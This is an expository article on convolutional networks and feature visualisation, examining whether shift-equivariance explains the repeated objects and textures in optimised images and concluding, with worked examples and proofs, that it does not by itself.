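# Why feature visualisations of convolutional networks show repeating motifs, and whether shift-equivariance explains them

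## Convolutional networks and feature visualisation

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mainly for images, that applies the same small sets of weights at every position of its input. Researchers were using such networks to recognise written characters in the 1990s. The networks became widely used after 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat earlier methods on ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand classes. Training sets the weights from labelled photographs, so nobody decides in advance what the network's intermediate stages will respond to.

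In feature visualisation, a researcher picks part of a trained network and has a computer construct an image that activates that part as strongly as possible. The results are often recognisable (fur, eyes, wheels, whole animals), and they often repeat the same thing many times. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) made images for the ladybird and butterfly classes of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and got clusters of ladybirds and clusters of butterflies. One possible explanation is that the network treats every position alike, so nothing in it favours one copy in one place. Whether this explanation works depends on what a convolutional layer computes and what the optimisation maximises.

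### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the red, green and blue values at each pixel. A filter, or kernel, is a small block of weights, for instance three pixels wide, three high and three channels deep. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe convolution as sliding the filter across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and writes the total into the corresponding position in a new grid. The completed grid is one channel of the layer's output, also known as a feature map. A layer has many filters, each producing its own channel, and the next layer takes all of these channels as its input.

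In symbols, the output of a typical layer at position $(x,y)$ in channel $z$, for an input $I$, is

$$h[x,y,z] = \max\Big(0,\; b_z + \sum_{i,j,c} w_z[i,j,c]\, I[x+i,\,y+j,\,c]\Big).$$

Here $w_z$ is the filter for channel $z$ and $b_z$ is a constant. The outer $\max(0,\cdot)$, called ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. A neuron is a single entry of this output, at one channel and one position, and its value is its activation.

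In the formula, the position $(x,y)$ indexes the image but not the weights, so all the neurons of a channel use the same filter. This is called weight sharing. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights however large the image is. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every number in the input. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 150,528 weights per neuron, and the weights for the top left corner need not match those for the bottom right. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that a fully connected network can still learn to detect the same edge in many places, but it has to learn each detector separately.

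The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and a stride of two roughly halves the width and height of the output. Padding is a border of extra values, usually zeros, that lets the filter extend past the edge of the image. For example, a 3 × 3 filter moving with stride 2 over a 5 × 5 image with a one-pixel border of zeros gives a 3 × 3 output. Pooling layers also slide a window and usually shrink the grid, but they take the maximum or average of the values inside the window and have no learned weights.

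At the end of a classifier, the grid has to become a list of class scores. Older designs do this with fully connected layers. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, the last with 1,000 outputs. Many later designs first average each channel over all positions, which is called global pooling.

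Because filters are small, each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. The region grows with depth. For a plain stack of $L$ layers with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

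Two layers of width-3 filters with stride 1 give each neuron in the second layer a receptive field 5 pixels wide. If the first layer has stride 2, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide, because each step in the second layer covers two pixels of the image. Pixels outside the receptive field have no effect on the neuron.

### Shift-equivariance and shift-invariance

A function $F$ is shift-equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the corresponding amount. It is shift-invariant if shifting its input leaves its output unchanged. Writing $T$ for a shift, Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, puts the two conditions in essentially this form:

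$$F(Tx) = T\,F(x) \quad\text{(equivariance)}, \qquad F(Tx) = F(x) \quad\text{(invariance)},$$

for every image $x$ and every shift $T$. (Readers who go to the signal-processing literature should beware: Bronstein and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, note that its textbooks routinely write "shift-invariant" for what is here shift-equivariant.)

A row of eight pixels is enough to show both. The row wraps around, so a value shifted off the right end reappears on the left. With a filter whose weights are 1 and 2, each output is the pixel at that position plus twice the pixel to its right.

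| | Pixels | Output of the filter | Sum of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 5 1 0 0 0 0 | 12 |
| Shifted right by two | 0 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 6 5 1 0 0 | 12 |

The pattern 6 5 1 moves two places to the right along with the pixels that produced it, so the convolution is shift-equivariant. Its sum stays at 12, because adding up the same numbers in different places gives the same total. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, state the general version: if $F$ is shift-equivariant, then

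$$\sum_m F(Tx)[m] = \sum_m (T\,F(x))[m] = \sum_m F(x)[m].$$

They also note that a chain of shift-equivariant functions is itself shift-equivariant. ReLU preserves this property because it acts on each entry separately, so the argument covers a deep stack of convolutions as well as a single one.

A linear map on a ring is shift-equivariant if and only if it is a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. The textbook chapter *Grids* writes a convolution as a matrix in which each diagonal repeats a single weight, and notes that a matrix commutes with shifts only if it has this form.

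Real networks are only approximately shift-equivariant, because padding affects the output near image edges, and strides and pooling discard positions. Zhang gives the example of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Taking the maximum of each successive pair gives 0 1 0 1, but after a shift of one pixel the same operation gives 1 1 1 1. This is not a shifted copy of the first output, and its sum is 4 instead of 2. A shift of two pixels would simply have moved the output by one position. Zhang also tested a VGG network, a standard deep classifier, using wrap-around edges to remove the effect of padding. Equivariance was exact up to the first pooling step. After that step, it held only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and the required multiple doubled with each further reduction in resolution.

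### Gradient ascent on an image

To train a network, a computer calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on the training images, and nudges all the weights accordingly. Feature visualisation uses the same machinery with the roles swapped. The weights stay fixed and the pixels change. If $a(x)$ is the activation of interest for an image $x$, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

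where $\eta$ is a small step size. The derivative, or gradient, gives for every pixel and colour the direction in which to change it so that $a$ goes up. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit the method to Erhan, Bengio and others, who named it activation maximisation. The starting image is usually random noise, although Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, took 2,560 steps for each image.

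One could instead search a collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron most, but real photographs contain many things at once. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of photographs that most activate a channel and all show a dog with a tennis ball. They leave it unclear whether the dog matters, or the ball, or both. Optimisation adds only what raises the activation, but the problem is not convex. It has many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs towards one that may not be the highest. The finished image therefore reflects both the network and the route the optimiser took, and the two are hard to separate by looking.

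### Four objectives

Although $a(x)$ could be anything, researchers mostly choose among four quantities. Here $h_n[x,y,z]$ is the activation in layer $n$ at position $(x,y)$ and channel $z$, and $S_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | $h_n[x,y,z]$, at one chosen position |
| Channel | $\sum_{x,y} h_n[x,y,z]$ |
| Layer | $\sum_{x,y,z} h_n[x,y,z]^2$ |
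| Class | $S_k$ |

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of the images in their article, and many people's idea of what a feature visualisation looks like comes from those images. The channel objective is also the default in Lucent, a widely available software library, whose documentation page *Native Objectives* defines it as a mean over positions instead of a sum. For an image of fixed size, the two differ by a constant factor, so the same images maximise both. The objective is still used, for example in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), which maximises the spatial average of a single feature map.

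The neuron and channel objectives respond differently to a shift. In the row of pixels above, the neuron at the second position has activation 6 for the original row and 0 for the shifted one, while the channel total is 12 for both. A neuron objective measures the activation at one position, so the gradient is zero for every pixel outside that neuron's receptive field, and the optimisation is confined to that field.

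The layer objective comes from DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced in *Inceptionism* (2015). They usually started with a photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected in it, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird gradually turned into a detailed bird. The square in the formula produces this feedback because the gradient of $h^2$ is $2h$ times the gradient of $h$, which gives neurons that are already more active more weight in the update to the pixels.

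For the class objective, most researchers maximise the score before the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities summing to one. Simonyan and colleagues gave the usual reason, that the probability of a class can be raised by lowering the scores of all the others, without making the image look any more like the class. They got poorer images when they maximised the probability instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert saw the same difference but were less sure of the cause, and suggested that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. The class score is shift-invariant if the network ends in global pooling and everything before that is exactly shift-equivariant. Fully connected layers at the end don't guarantee this invariance, because they can weight the same feature differently in different places.

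### Noise and regularisers

Without constraints, gradient ascent on raw pixels seldom produces a recognisable image. Nguyen and colleagues show an image, optimised for a classifier's "bell pepper" output, that the network labels a bell pepper but that looks like fine-grained static to a person. Most images that a computer can store don't look like anything, and for any given neuron, some of them activate it strongly. Strides and pooling seem to worsen the problem because each imprints a checkerboard pattern on the gradient, although Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand the effect. The same kind of gradient step, starting from a photograph, produces adversarial examples, which are images with an alteration, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label.

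The remedy is a regulariser, an addition to the procedure that steers it towards some images and away from others. In the simplest case it is a penalty $R(x)$, and the problem becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values. A common alternative is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. The formula is still standard, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it as it stands. People also use the word more loosely for blurring or jittering the image between steps. Nearly every published feature visualisation depends on some such choice, which means that a preference of the regulariser can pass for a preference of the network.

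### Where the copies could come from

Nguyen and colleagues report that, with a regulariser, the image for the bell pepper class may show several scattered segments of pepper instead of one whole pepper. They suggest that the network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, that suffice to tell peppers from other things. They also suggest that the cause may instead be optimising pixel by pixel, which makes it easy to add another fragment and hard to keep a whole object coherent. Neither explanation includes weight sharing or the objective. But a channel objective sums activations over the whole image, so a second copy might raise the total whatever the network had learned.

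Zhu and Cangelosi favour the local-cue explanation for their ladybirds. In their comparison, the same procedure produced more spatially coherent images from InceptionV3 than from MobileNet, although both are convolutional networks. This was judged by eye on a handful of classes, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that sharing filters across positions does not by itself determine how much an image repeats. The causes may well act together, and it is still unclear how much of the repetition comes from the architecture and how much from the objective, the learned features or the optimiser.

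## What repeats in the images

"Repetition" in optimised images can mean at least three things. One is a checkerboard only a few pixels across, which people often mistake for noise until they enlarge the image. Another is a texture such as fur, which fills the image and has no outline. The third is an object, or a recognisable part of one, that appears several times, like the ladybirds that Zhu and Cangelosi got from MobileNet. Shift-equivariance might explain the textures and the duplicated objects, but the checkerboards have a different cause.

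### Checkerboards

In gradient ascent, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of contributions from every filter window that contains the pixel. If a filter is three pixels wide and has stride 1, every pixel away from the edges lies in three windows. With stride 2, the windows cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on, so away from the edges, even pixels lie in two windows and odd pixels in one. If every weight is 1 and every output has gradient 1, the gradient there alternates between 2 and 1. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, point out that the imbalance is worse in two dimensions, because the factors for rows and columns multiply. Some pixels then receive four times as many contributions as others.

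The right weights would cancel the effect. In this example, an even pixel receives the sum of the two outer weights and an odd pixel receives the middle one, so the filter 1 2 1 gives a uniform gradient. But few useful filters meet this condition. Odena and colleagues studied networks that generate images, which enlarge a small grid with the same operation that carries gradients backwards through a convolution. They found that these networks did not learn to avoid checkerboards completely. The pattern was there even when the weights were random, so learned features cannot be its source, at least in generators.

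Max pooling adds another disturbance because it passes the gradient only to the pixel that held the maximum. In a 2 × 2 window, the other three pixels receive no gradient. The position of the maximum depends on the image, so the resulting pattern is less regular than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the more disorderly fine noise in DeepDream images.

They also ran DeepDream with the network at a fixed position over the image, which produced severe artefacts. Moving it to a different position at each step reduced the artefacts, because checkerboards at different offsets partly cancel. In another experiment, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which an image generator learns from the gradients of a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A stride of 2 in the second network's first layer produced a strong pattern with a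 period of two pixels, while an ordinary convolution there produced only a very mild one.

Checkerboards appear because the stride gives even and odd pixels different amounts of influence. This is close to the opposite of the explanation under test, in which no position is special. The pattern repeats every two pixels, which is the smallest shift to which a stride-2 layer is equivariant. Checkerboards are therefore a sign of imperfect shift-equivariance, and their spacing depends on the strides, not on the objects in the image.

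However, strides multiply with depth, so these patterns need not all be tiny. In AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, neighbouring neurons in the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart in the image, according to *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016). An artefact with that spacing could be mistaken for a small motif.

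Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still call high-frequency noise a central challenge. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended feature visualisation to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and cite checkerboard gradients as one reason the optimisation drifts into noise. In their tuning runs, every feature ended as high-frequency noise unless they started from a plausible picture.

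### Duplicated objects and parts

When Simonyan and colleagues published their class images in 2013, they remarked only that a single image captures different aspects of a class's appearance. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, criticised the early images for repeating recognisable fragments that don't fit together, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, or eyes without faces. They cited the images of Simonyan and colleagues and earlier work by Mahendran and Vedaldi. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, so the copies in their images cannot have come from random noise in the starting image.

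Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune then compared the optimised images with the network's training photographs. A typical photograph in the "beacon" class shows one lighthouse, while the images optimised for that class show many lighthouses, or many patches of lighthouse. They report that the vast majority of training photographs contain no such repetition, but give no counts. If they are right, the network is not simply reproducing the layout of its training data, though local cues learned from that data could still cause the repetition.

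The lighthouses multiplied under several different regularisers, including blurring and total variation, so no single regulariser seems to be responsible. Jitter is particularly informative here. Moving the image between steps weakens checkerboards, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it did not cure the repeated fragments. The two kinds of repetition can therefore come apart in practice as well as in theory. (What did reduce the fragments was a procedure that favours the centre of the image.)

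Some of their tests began from a real photograph instead of noise. For the "fishing reel" class, one photograph contained a single fish, and the optimisation added more fish but no reels. The repeated motif in this example is not the object the class names, but fish often appear with reels in the training photographs.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found similar repetition when they applied a version of DeepDream to a photograph of a red fox, one layer at a time, in a network called VGG-M. The last convolutional layer mostly exaggerated the head. The fully connected layers above it produced mixtures of fox heads, with several new ones in the background. Their class images, which started from noise, contained several easily recognisable parts or even whole instances of the object, but the arrangement was "fragmented and scrambled". VGG-VD-16, a deeper model, tended to produce much larger objects than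 AlexNet, so fewer could fit in an image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also found copies when the objective did not reward higher activation. They used a technique called inversion, recording a layer's response to a photograph and then optimising a noise image until it produced nearly the same response. Inverting one of VGG-VD-16's fully connected layers for photographs of a spoonbill and a monkey gave several copies of each animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Because the objective penalises responses that are too strong as well as too weak, the copies can't be there just to raise the total activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deepest layers treat the original photograph and a scramble of its parts as equivalent. This fits the idea that the network discards information about where things are and how many there are. It does not show whether weight sharing, pooling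 or training causes the loss, and the regularised optimiser may have influenced which scrambled version appeared.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune report that images for neurons in convolutional layers often contain a single centred object, while images for neurons in fully connected layers more often contain several. But they optimised each convolutional neuron at one position and showed an image the size of its receptive field, which leaves little room for a second copy. The fully connected neurons had the whole image. The comparison therefore can't establish whether convolution discourages copies or the smaller area limits them.

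### Fruit and fur

A repeating motif is a recognisable pattern or object part that appears several times in one optimised image. This definition works well for images of lighthouses but less well for other images.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune visualised the "grocery store" class by sorting its training photographs into clusters, averaging 15 photographs from each cluster, and using each average as a starting image. Some of the results show rows of apples, artichokes or oranges, as do many of the real photographs in the class. This repetition is true to the data, and a network that responded only to a single apple would not have fully learned the class. (The fruit was so convincing that the network rated two of the images more likely to be "custard apple" and "fig" than "grocery store".) The starting images may have contributed to the rows, although the optimisation often departed from their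 outlines and produced objects of a different size. Repetition needs explaining when it exceeds what the photographs contain, as it does in the lighthouse images but may not in the rows of apples.

A single visualisation can mislead viewers about what a unit detects. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert discuss a unit in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, whose ordinary visualisation shows eyes and downward-curving edges. A viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the three researchers optimised several images together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. The real photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

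One can count the eyes in such an image because each has a boundary, but fur has no distinct copies to count, since any sufficiently large patch looks much like any other. The eyes may also be incidental. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that the pressure to make images different can introduce unrelated details such as eyes. Someone who counted eyes and reported a repeated motif would be measuring something other than the feature the unit mostly responds to.

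### Tileable and non-tileable features

In *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, Herdt and Maass (2024) devised a test of whether a feature in a convolutional image generator behaves like fur or like an eye. Their main models were three versions of the generator StyleGAN2, trained on wild animals, churches and tissue samples. They worked at a layer with a 16 × 16 grid of positions. Each position holds a list of numbers, one for each channel, which they call an activation vector.

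They generated 2,048 images and took the activation vector at one random position in each. For every vector they produced two new images. In one, they copied the vector to all 256 positions. In the other, they copied it only to small blocks in a grid and left the original activations in between. If the vector encodes something like fur, the blocks should look the same in both images. To check this, they passed both images through part of a trained classifier, averaged its activations over the blocks in each image, and measured how closely the two averages point in the same direction (their cosine similarity).

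Vectors with high similarity encoded textures such as fur, and Herdt and Maass call these features tileable. Some vectors with low similarity encoded eyes. The grid produced a neat array of eyes, but the full field produced one stretched eye near the top of the image and fur everywhere else. Non-tileable features apparently need contrast with their surroundings. Blocks two or three positions wide worked best, because larger ones stretched the object and smaller ones sometimes failed to produce it.

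Both kinds of feature occurred in the same generator, at the same layer, with the same filters at every position, so weight sharing alone cannot determine whether a pattern spreads continuously or appears as separate objects. That depends on what the filters have learned. Herdt and Maass did not test whether the same holds in a classifier, where copies of an eye might keep some distance from one another while fur fills every gap. They also set the activations by hand, so they placed the array of eyes themselves. Their experiment is about which patterns can be tiled, and it leaves open why an optimiser would tile them in a feature visualisation.

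Something in the generator must distinguish one position from another, because the image has a stretched eye near the top edge and fur below. If every layer after the 16 × 16 grid were perfectly shift-equivariant, a uniform field of activations could produce only a uniform image, or at most a small pattern repeating at the spacing of the grid. Padding at the edges and the random noise that StyleGAN2 normally adds at each layer are obvious candidates.

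### Measuring repetition

Almost everything above rests on people looking at pictures. There are standard ways to do better. Autocorrelation compares an image with a shifted copy of itself. For a shift $d$, with edges that wrap around, it is

$$A(d) = \sum_p x[p]\,x[p+d],$$

where $p$ runs over all pixels. (In practice one subtracts the average brightness first.) Here it is for three rows of eight pixels that contain the motif 3 1 once or twice.

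| Row | Pixels | $A(0)$ | $A(1)$ | $A(2)$ | $A(3)$ | $A(4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 3 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies, evenly spaced | 3 1 0 0 3 1 0 0 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Two copies, unevenly spaced | 3 1 0 3 1 0 0 0 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

When the spacing is even, the row shifted by four matches the original exactly, so the value at that shift is as high as at zero. The peak is only half as high when the spacing is uneven. Many copies at irregular distances would spread the signal over many small peaks, and copies that differ in size or pose, like Mahendran and Vedaldi's spoonbills, might leave no clear peak.

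The Fourier spectrum contains the same information in another form. Any image is a sum of Fourier modes, waves of one frequency and direction that extend across the whole image. Each mode has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The squared magnitudes are the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, so regularly spaced copies appear as sharp peaks in the spectrum. Checkerboards also produce peaks, at periods set by the strides, so one would have to exclude these before attributing a peak to a motif.

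Neither measure would work on some recent visualisations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method that optimises only the phases and keeps the magnitudes fixed. According to *Feature Accentuation* (2024), the original version, called MACO, used the average magnitudes of ImageNet photographs. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the autocorrelation, whatever the image shows, so neither measure could distinguish one lighthouse from five. The constraint also rules out perfectly regular tiling, which would need most of the magnitudes to be zero, but it allows irregular copies.

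An object detector, a network trained to find and outline objects in photographs, could count lighthouses regardless of their spacing. It would be less reliable on headless ostriches and loose patches of lighthouse, which are unlike anything in its training data, and it would have nothing to count in an image of fur. For objects, it would be useful to compare the count in the optimised images with the count in training photographs of the same class, to allow for classes such as grocery store, where the photographs already contain repeated objects.

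Nobody seems to have published measurements of this kind for feature visualisations. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how natural their reconstructions were by comparing histograms of the sizes of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels with those for photographs. These histograms don't include where the changes occur, so they can't be used to distinguish one bird from a scramble of bird parts. Szokalski and Modrzejewski still judged their 2026 results by eye because, they argued, there is no accepted metric for whether a person can interpret an image. Counting copies is a narrower problem that doesn't require such a metric.

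## Does shift-equivariance imply a repeating image?

Written out as an argument, the explanation from shift-equivariance has three steps:

1. Every layer of the network is shift-equivariant.
2. The objective adds up activations over all positions, so it is shift-invariant.
3. Therefore the image that maximises the objective contains the same motif many times.

The nearest published statement comes from Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*. They made images for the Border Terrier class of a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, in a version trained to resist adversarial examples. Most of the recognisable content ended up near the edges unless they began the optimisation at the centre, and they blamed "the shift invariance of the networks". This is a weaker claim than the argument above. They write that shift-invariance allows the content to scatter, not that it forces it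 to, and they are talking about where the content goes, not how many copies there are. (An optimiser with no preference among positions would put most of the content away from the centre anyway. The strip within a quarter of the image's width from an edge makes up three quarters of the area.)

Under ideal conditions, step 2 does follow from step 1. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2.

### From shift-equivariance to shift-invariance

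Suppose that every layer has stride 1 and that the borders wrap around. One dimension and one channel are enough for the proof, since more of either only add indices. Let $T_d$ shift a row of $N$ pixels by $d$ places, so that $(T_d x)[m] = x[m-d]$, with positions counted around the ring. For a layer with filter $w$ and bias $b$,

$$h(T_d x)[m] = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i w[i]\,x[m+i-d]\Big) = h(x)[m-d].$$

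The second equality holds because weight sharing gives the neurons at $m$ and $m-d$ the same filter and bias. It also requires position $m-d$ to always exist, so the borders must wrap around. With a larger stride, the output would have no entry at some positions $m-d$. The result extends to the whole stack because a chain of shift-equivariant layers is itself shift-equivariant.

The sum over positions is then shift-invariant, as it was for the row of eight pixels, because a shift only reorders the numbers being added. The sum of squares in the layer objective is shift-invariant for the same reason. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan, 2020) makes this point for any operation after the convolutions that ignores position, including the maximum over all positions. The objective stays shift-invariant with common regularisers such as a penalty on squared pixel values, or total variation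 if it also wraps around.

Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. Exact equivariance is still the right assumption for checking the logic, because it is the case most favourable to the hypothesis.

### From shift-invariance to repetition

Let $a$ be a shift-invariant objective and $x^*$ an image that maximises it. Then $a(T_d x^*) = a(x^*)$ for every $d$, so every shifted copy of $x^*$ also maximises $a$. For example, an image with one lighthouse on the left scores the same as an image with the same lighthouse on the right, but shift-invariance does not determine the score of an image with both.

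Moustrou, Riener and Verdure (2023), in *Symmetries in polynomial optimization*, note that the symmetries of a problem map its set of optimal points onto itself, while a single optimal point may have no symmetry. If a problem has only one optimal point, that point must be symmetric. Walsh, in *Symmetry within and between solutions*, illustrates the difference between the symmetry of a problem and that of its solutions with magic squares, which are grids of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same total. There are eight ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 9 in such a square, and rotating or reflecting any of them gives another of the eight. But no single square looks the same after a rotation or reflection, because each number appears only once.

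A shift-invariant objective can likewise have a best image with one object on a blank background. Suppose the objective is a channel's highest activation anywhere in the image, minus a penalty on squared pixel values measured from mid-grey. *Particular object retrieval with integral max-pooling of CNN activations* (2015), which describes comparing photographs by such maxima, notes that translation doesn't affect them. The highest activation occurs at some neuron, and only the pixels in that neuron's receptive field affect it. Turning the other pixels mid-grey can't lower the maximum, and it reduces the penalty. So every best image is blank outside a single receptive field, whatever the network has learned.

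A sum, which is what the argument was about, can have the same result as a maximum. In this example, the image is a ring of eight pixels, again measured from mid-grey, so negative values are darker. The network is a single convolutional layer with one filter two pixels wide, followed by ReLU, and the objective is the sum of its output. A limit on contrast replaces the penalty and requires the squares of the pixel values to add up to at most 8.

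| Filter | Bias | A best image | Score | Number of best images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 | 8 | 2 |
| 1, −1 | −3 | 2 −2 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 8 |

All three networks are exactly shift-equivariant, and their objectives are exactly shift-invariant. The best image for one network is flat. For another, it contains four copies of a small motif, a light pixel followed by a dark one. For the last, it contains a single copy, which can be in any of eight places.

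To check the results for the filter 1, −1, suppose $k$ outputs are active, in $g$ separate runs of neighbouring positions. Within a run, the intermediate pixels cancel, leaving the first pixel minus the pixel just after the last active position. The total therefore depends on $2g$ different pixels, half added and half subtracted, and the limit on contrast caps it at $\sqrt{8 \cdot 2g} = 4\sqrt{g}$. With no bias, the cap rises with the number of runs, and a ring of eight has room for four. With a bias of −3, the cap becomes $4\sqrt{g} - 3k$, which is positive only for a single active output. Splitting the contrast between two copies would give pixel values of about 1.4 and −1.4. The filter would then produce about 2.8 at each copy, below the threshold of 3, so the score would be zero.

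In a real network, training sets the bias. Whether a second copy increases the objective depends on the bias and other details of the features and the objective, which shift-invariance does not determine.

### Perfect symmetry gives a flat image

If no position in an image is special, the image stays the same under every shift. All its pixels must then have the same value, so the image is a single colour.

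Arguments of this kind are very old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* gives the example of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equivalent bundles of hay, has no reason to prefer one, and starves because it eats neither bundle.

There is a class of objectives for which the flat image really is a best image. A function is concave if its value at an average of several images is never lower than the average of its values at those images. Given a best image $x^*$ of a concave, shift-invariant objective, one can average it over all its shifts:

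$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_d T_d x^*, \qquad a(\bar{x}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_d a(T_d x^*) = a(x^*).$$

Every pixel of $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the pixels of $x^*$, so $\bar{x}$ is constant. It scores at least as high as the best image, and it satisfies the contrast limit because averaging cannot raise the sum of squares. *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (2024) gives this argument for minimising a convex function, which is the same problem with the sign reversed, and extends it to infinite groups of symmetries.

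The averaging argument works for the filter 1, 1 in the table because, for images with no negative pixels, ReLU has no effect and the score is twice the sum of the pixels, which is a concave function. For the filter 1, −1, averaging the alternating image over its shifts gives zero everywhere, and the score drops from 8 to 0. A sum of ReLU outputs from one layer is convex, which reverses the inequality, so averaging can never raise the score. Deep networks are in general neither concave nor convex, so we can't use the averaging argument to determine what their best images look like. Where symmetry does determine a best image, that image is blank, so it doesn't help explain repeating motifs.

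A motif repeated at a fixed spacing keeps only some of the symmetry. Four of the eight possible shifts, including the shift by zero, leave the alternating row unchanged. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels with a motif every 56 pixels in both directions, only 16 of the 50,176 possible shifts do. Symmetry doesn't explain why the spacing would be 56 pixels rather than 28, or why the motif would repeat at all. Many published images are even less regular. The animal parts in the images of Mahendran and Vedaldi differ in size and lie at irregular distances, so only the shift by zero leaves such an image unchanged, as with an image of a single fox.

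In physics, symmetric laws can produce either a repeating pattern or a single asymmetric result. Hazewinkel (1985), in *Symmetry, Bifurcations and Pattern Formation*, describes a wide layer of fluid heated from below. At a small temperature difference, heat passes through by conduction and the layer is the same everywhere. At a larger one, the fluid begins to circulate and may form parallel rolls or a honeycomb of hexagonal cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a vertical stick with a force pressing straight down on its top. When the force is large enough, the stick bends to one side, even though every direction was equally available. Hazewinkel remarks that the difficulty with patterns like those in the fluid is to explain their regularity, and how one of several possible patterns comes about, rather than the fact that something happens. Feature visualisation presents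 the same difficulty, and the fact that the filters are the same everywhere does not resolve it.

### What gradient ascent preserves

The argument so far has been about images that maximise the objective, but gradient ascent may never reach one. Shift-equivariance might instead affect the path gradient ascent takes from its starting image.

If $a(T_d x) = a(x)$ for every image, then differentiating both sides gives

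$$\nabla a(T_d x) = T_d\,\nabla a(x),$$

because $T_d$ only rearranges pixels. The gradient of a shift-invariant objective is therefore shift-equivariant. Simonyan and colleagues give a more concrete way to see this: the gradient passes backwards through a convolutional layer by another convolution, with the filter flipped. A step of gradient ascent from a shifted image is then the shifted version of the original step:

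$$T_d x_t + \eta\,\nabla a(T_d x_t) = T_d\big(x_t + \eta\,\nabla a(x_t)\big) = T_d x_{t+1}.$$

Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* for any finite group of symmetries that preserve distances. They conclude that if a shift leaves $x_t$ unchanged, so that $T_d x_t = x_t$, then the equation gives $T_d x_{t+1} = x_{t+1}$. Gradient ascent can therefore add symmetry to an image but never remove it. A starting image of one colour stays one colour, although the colour may change, and a starting image that repeats every 56 pixels still does so at the end. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) proves the same result outside image classifiers, for t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map.

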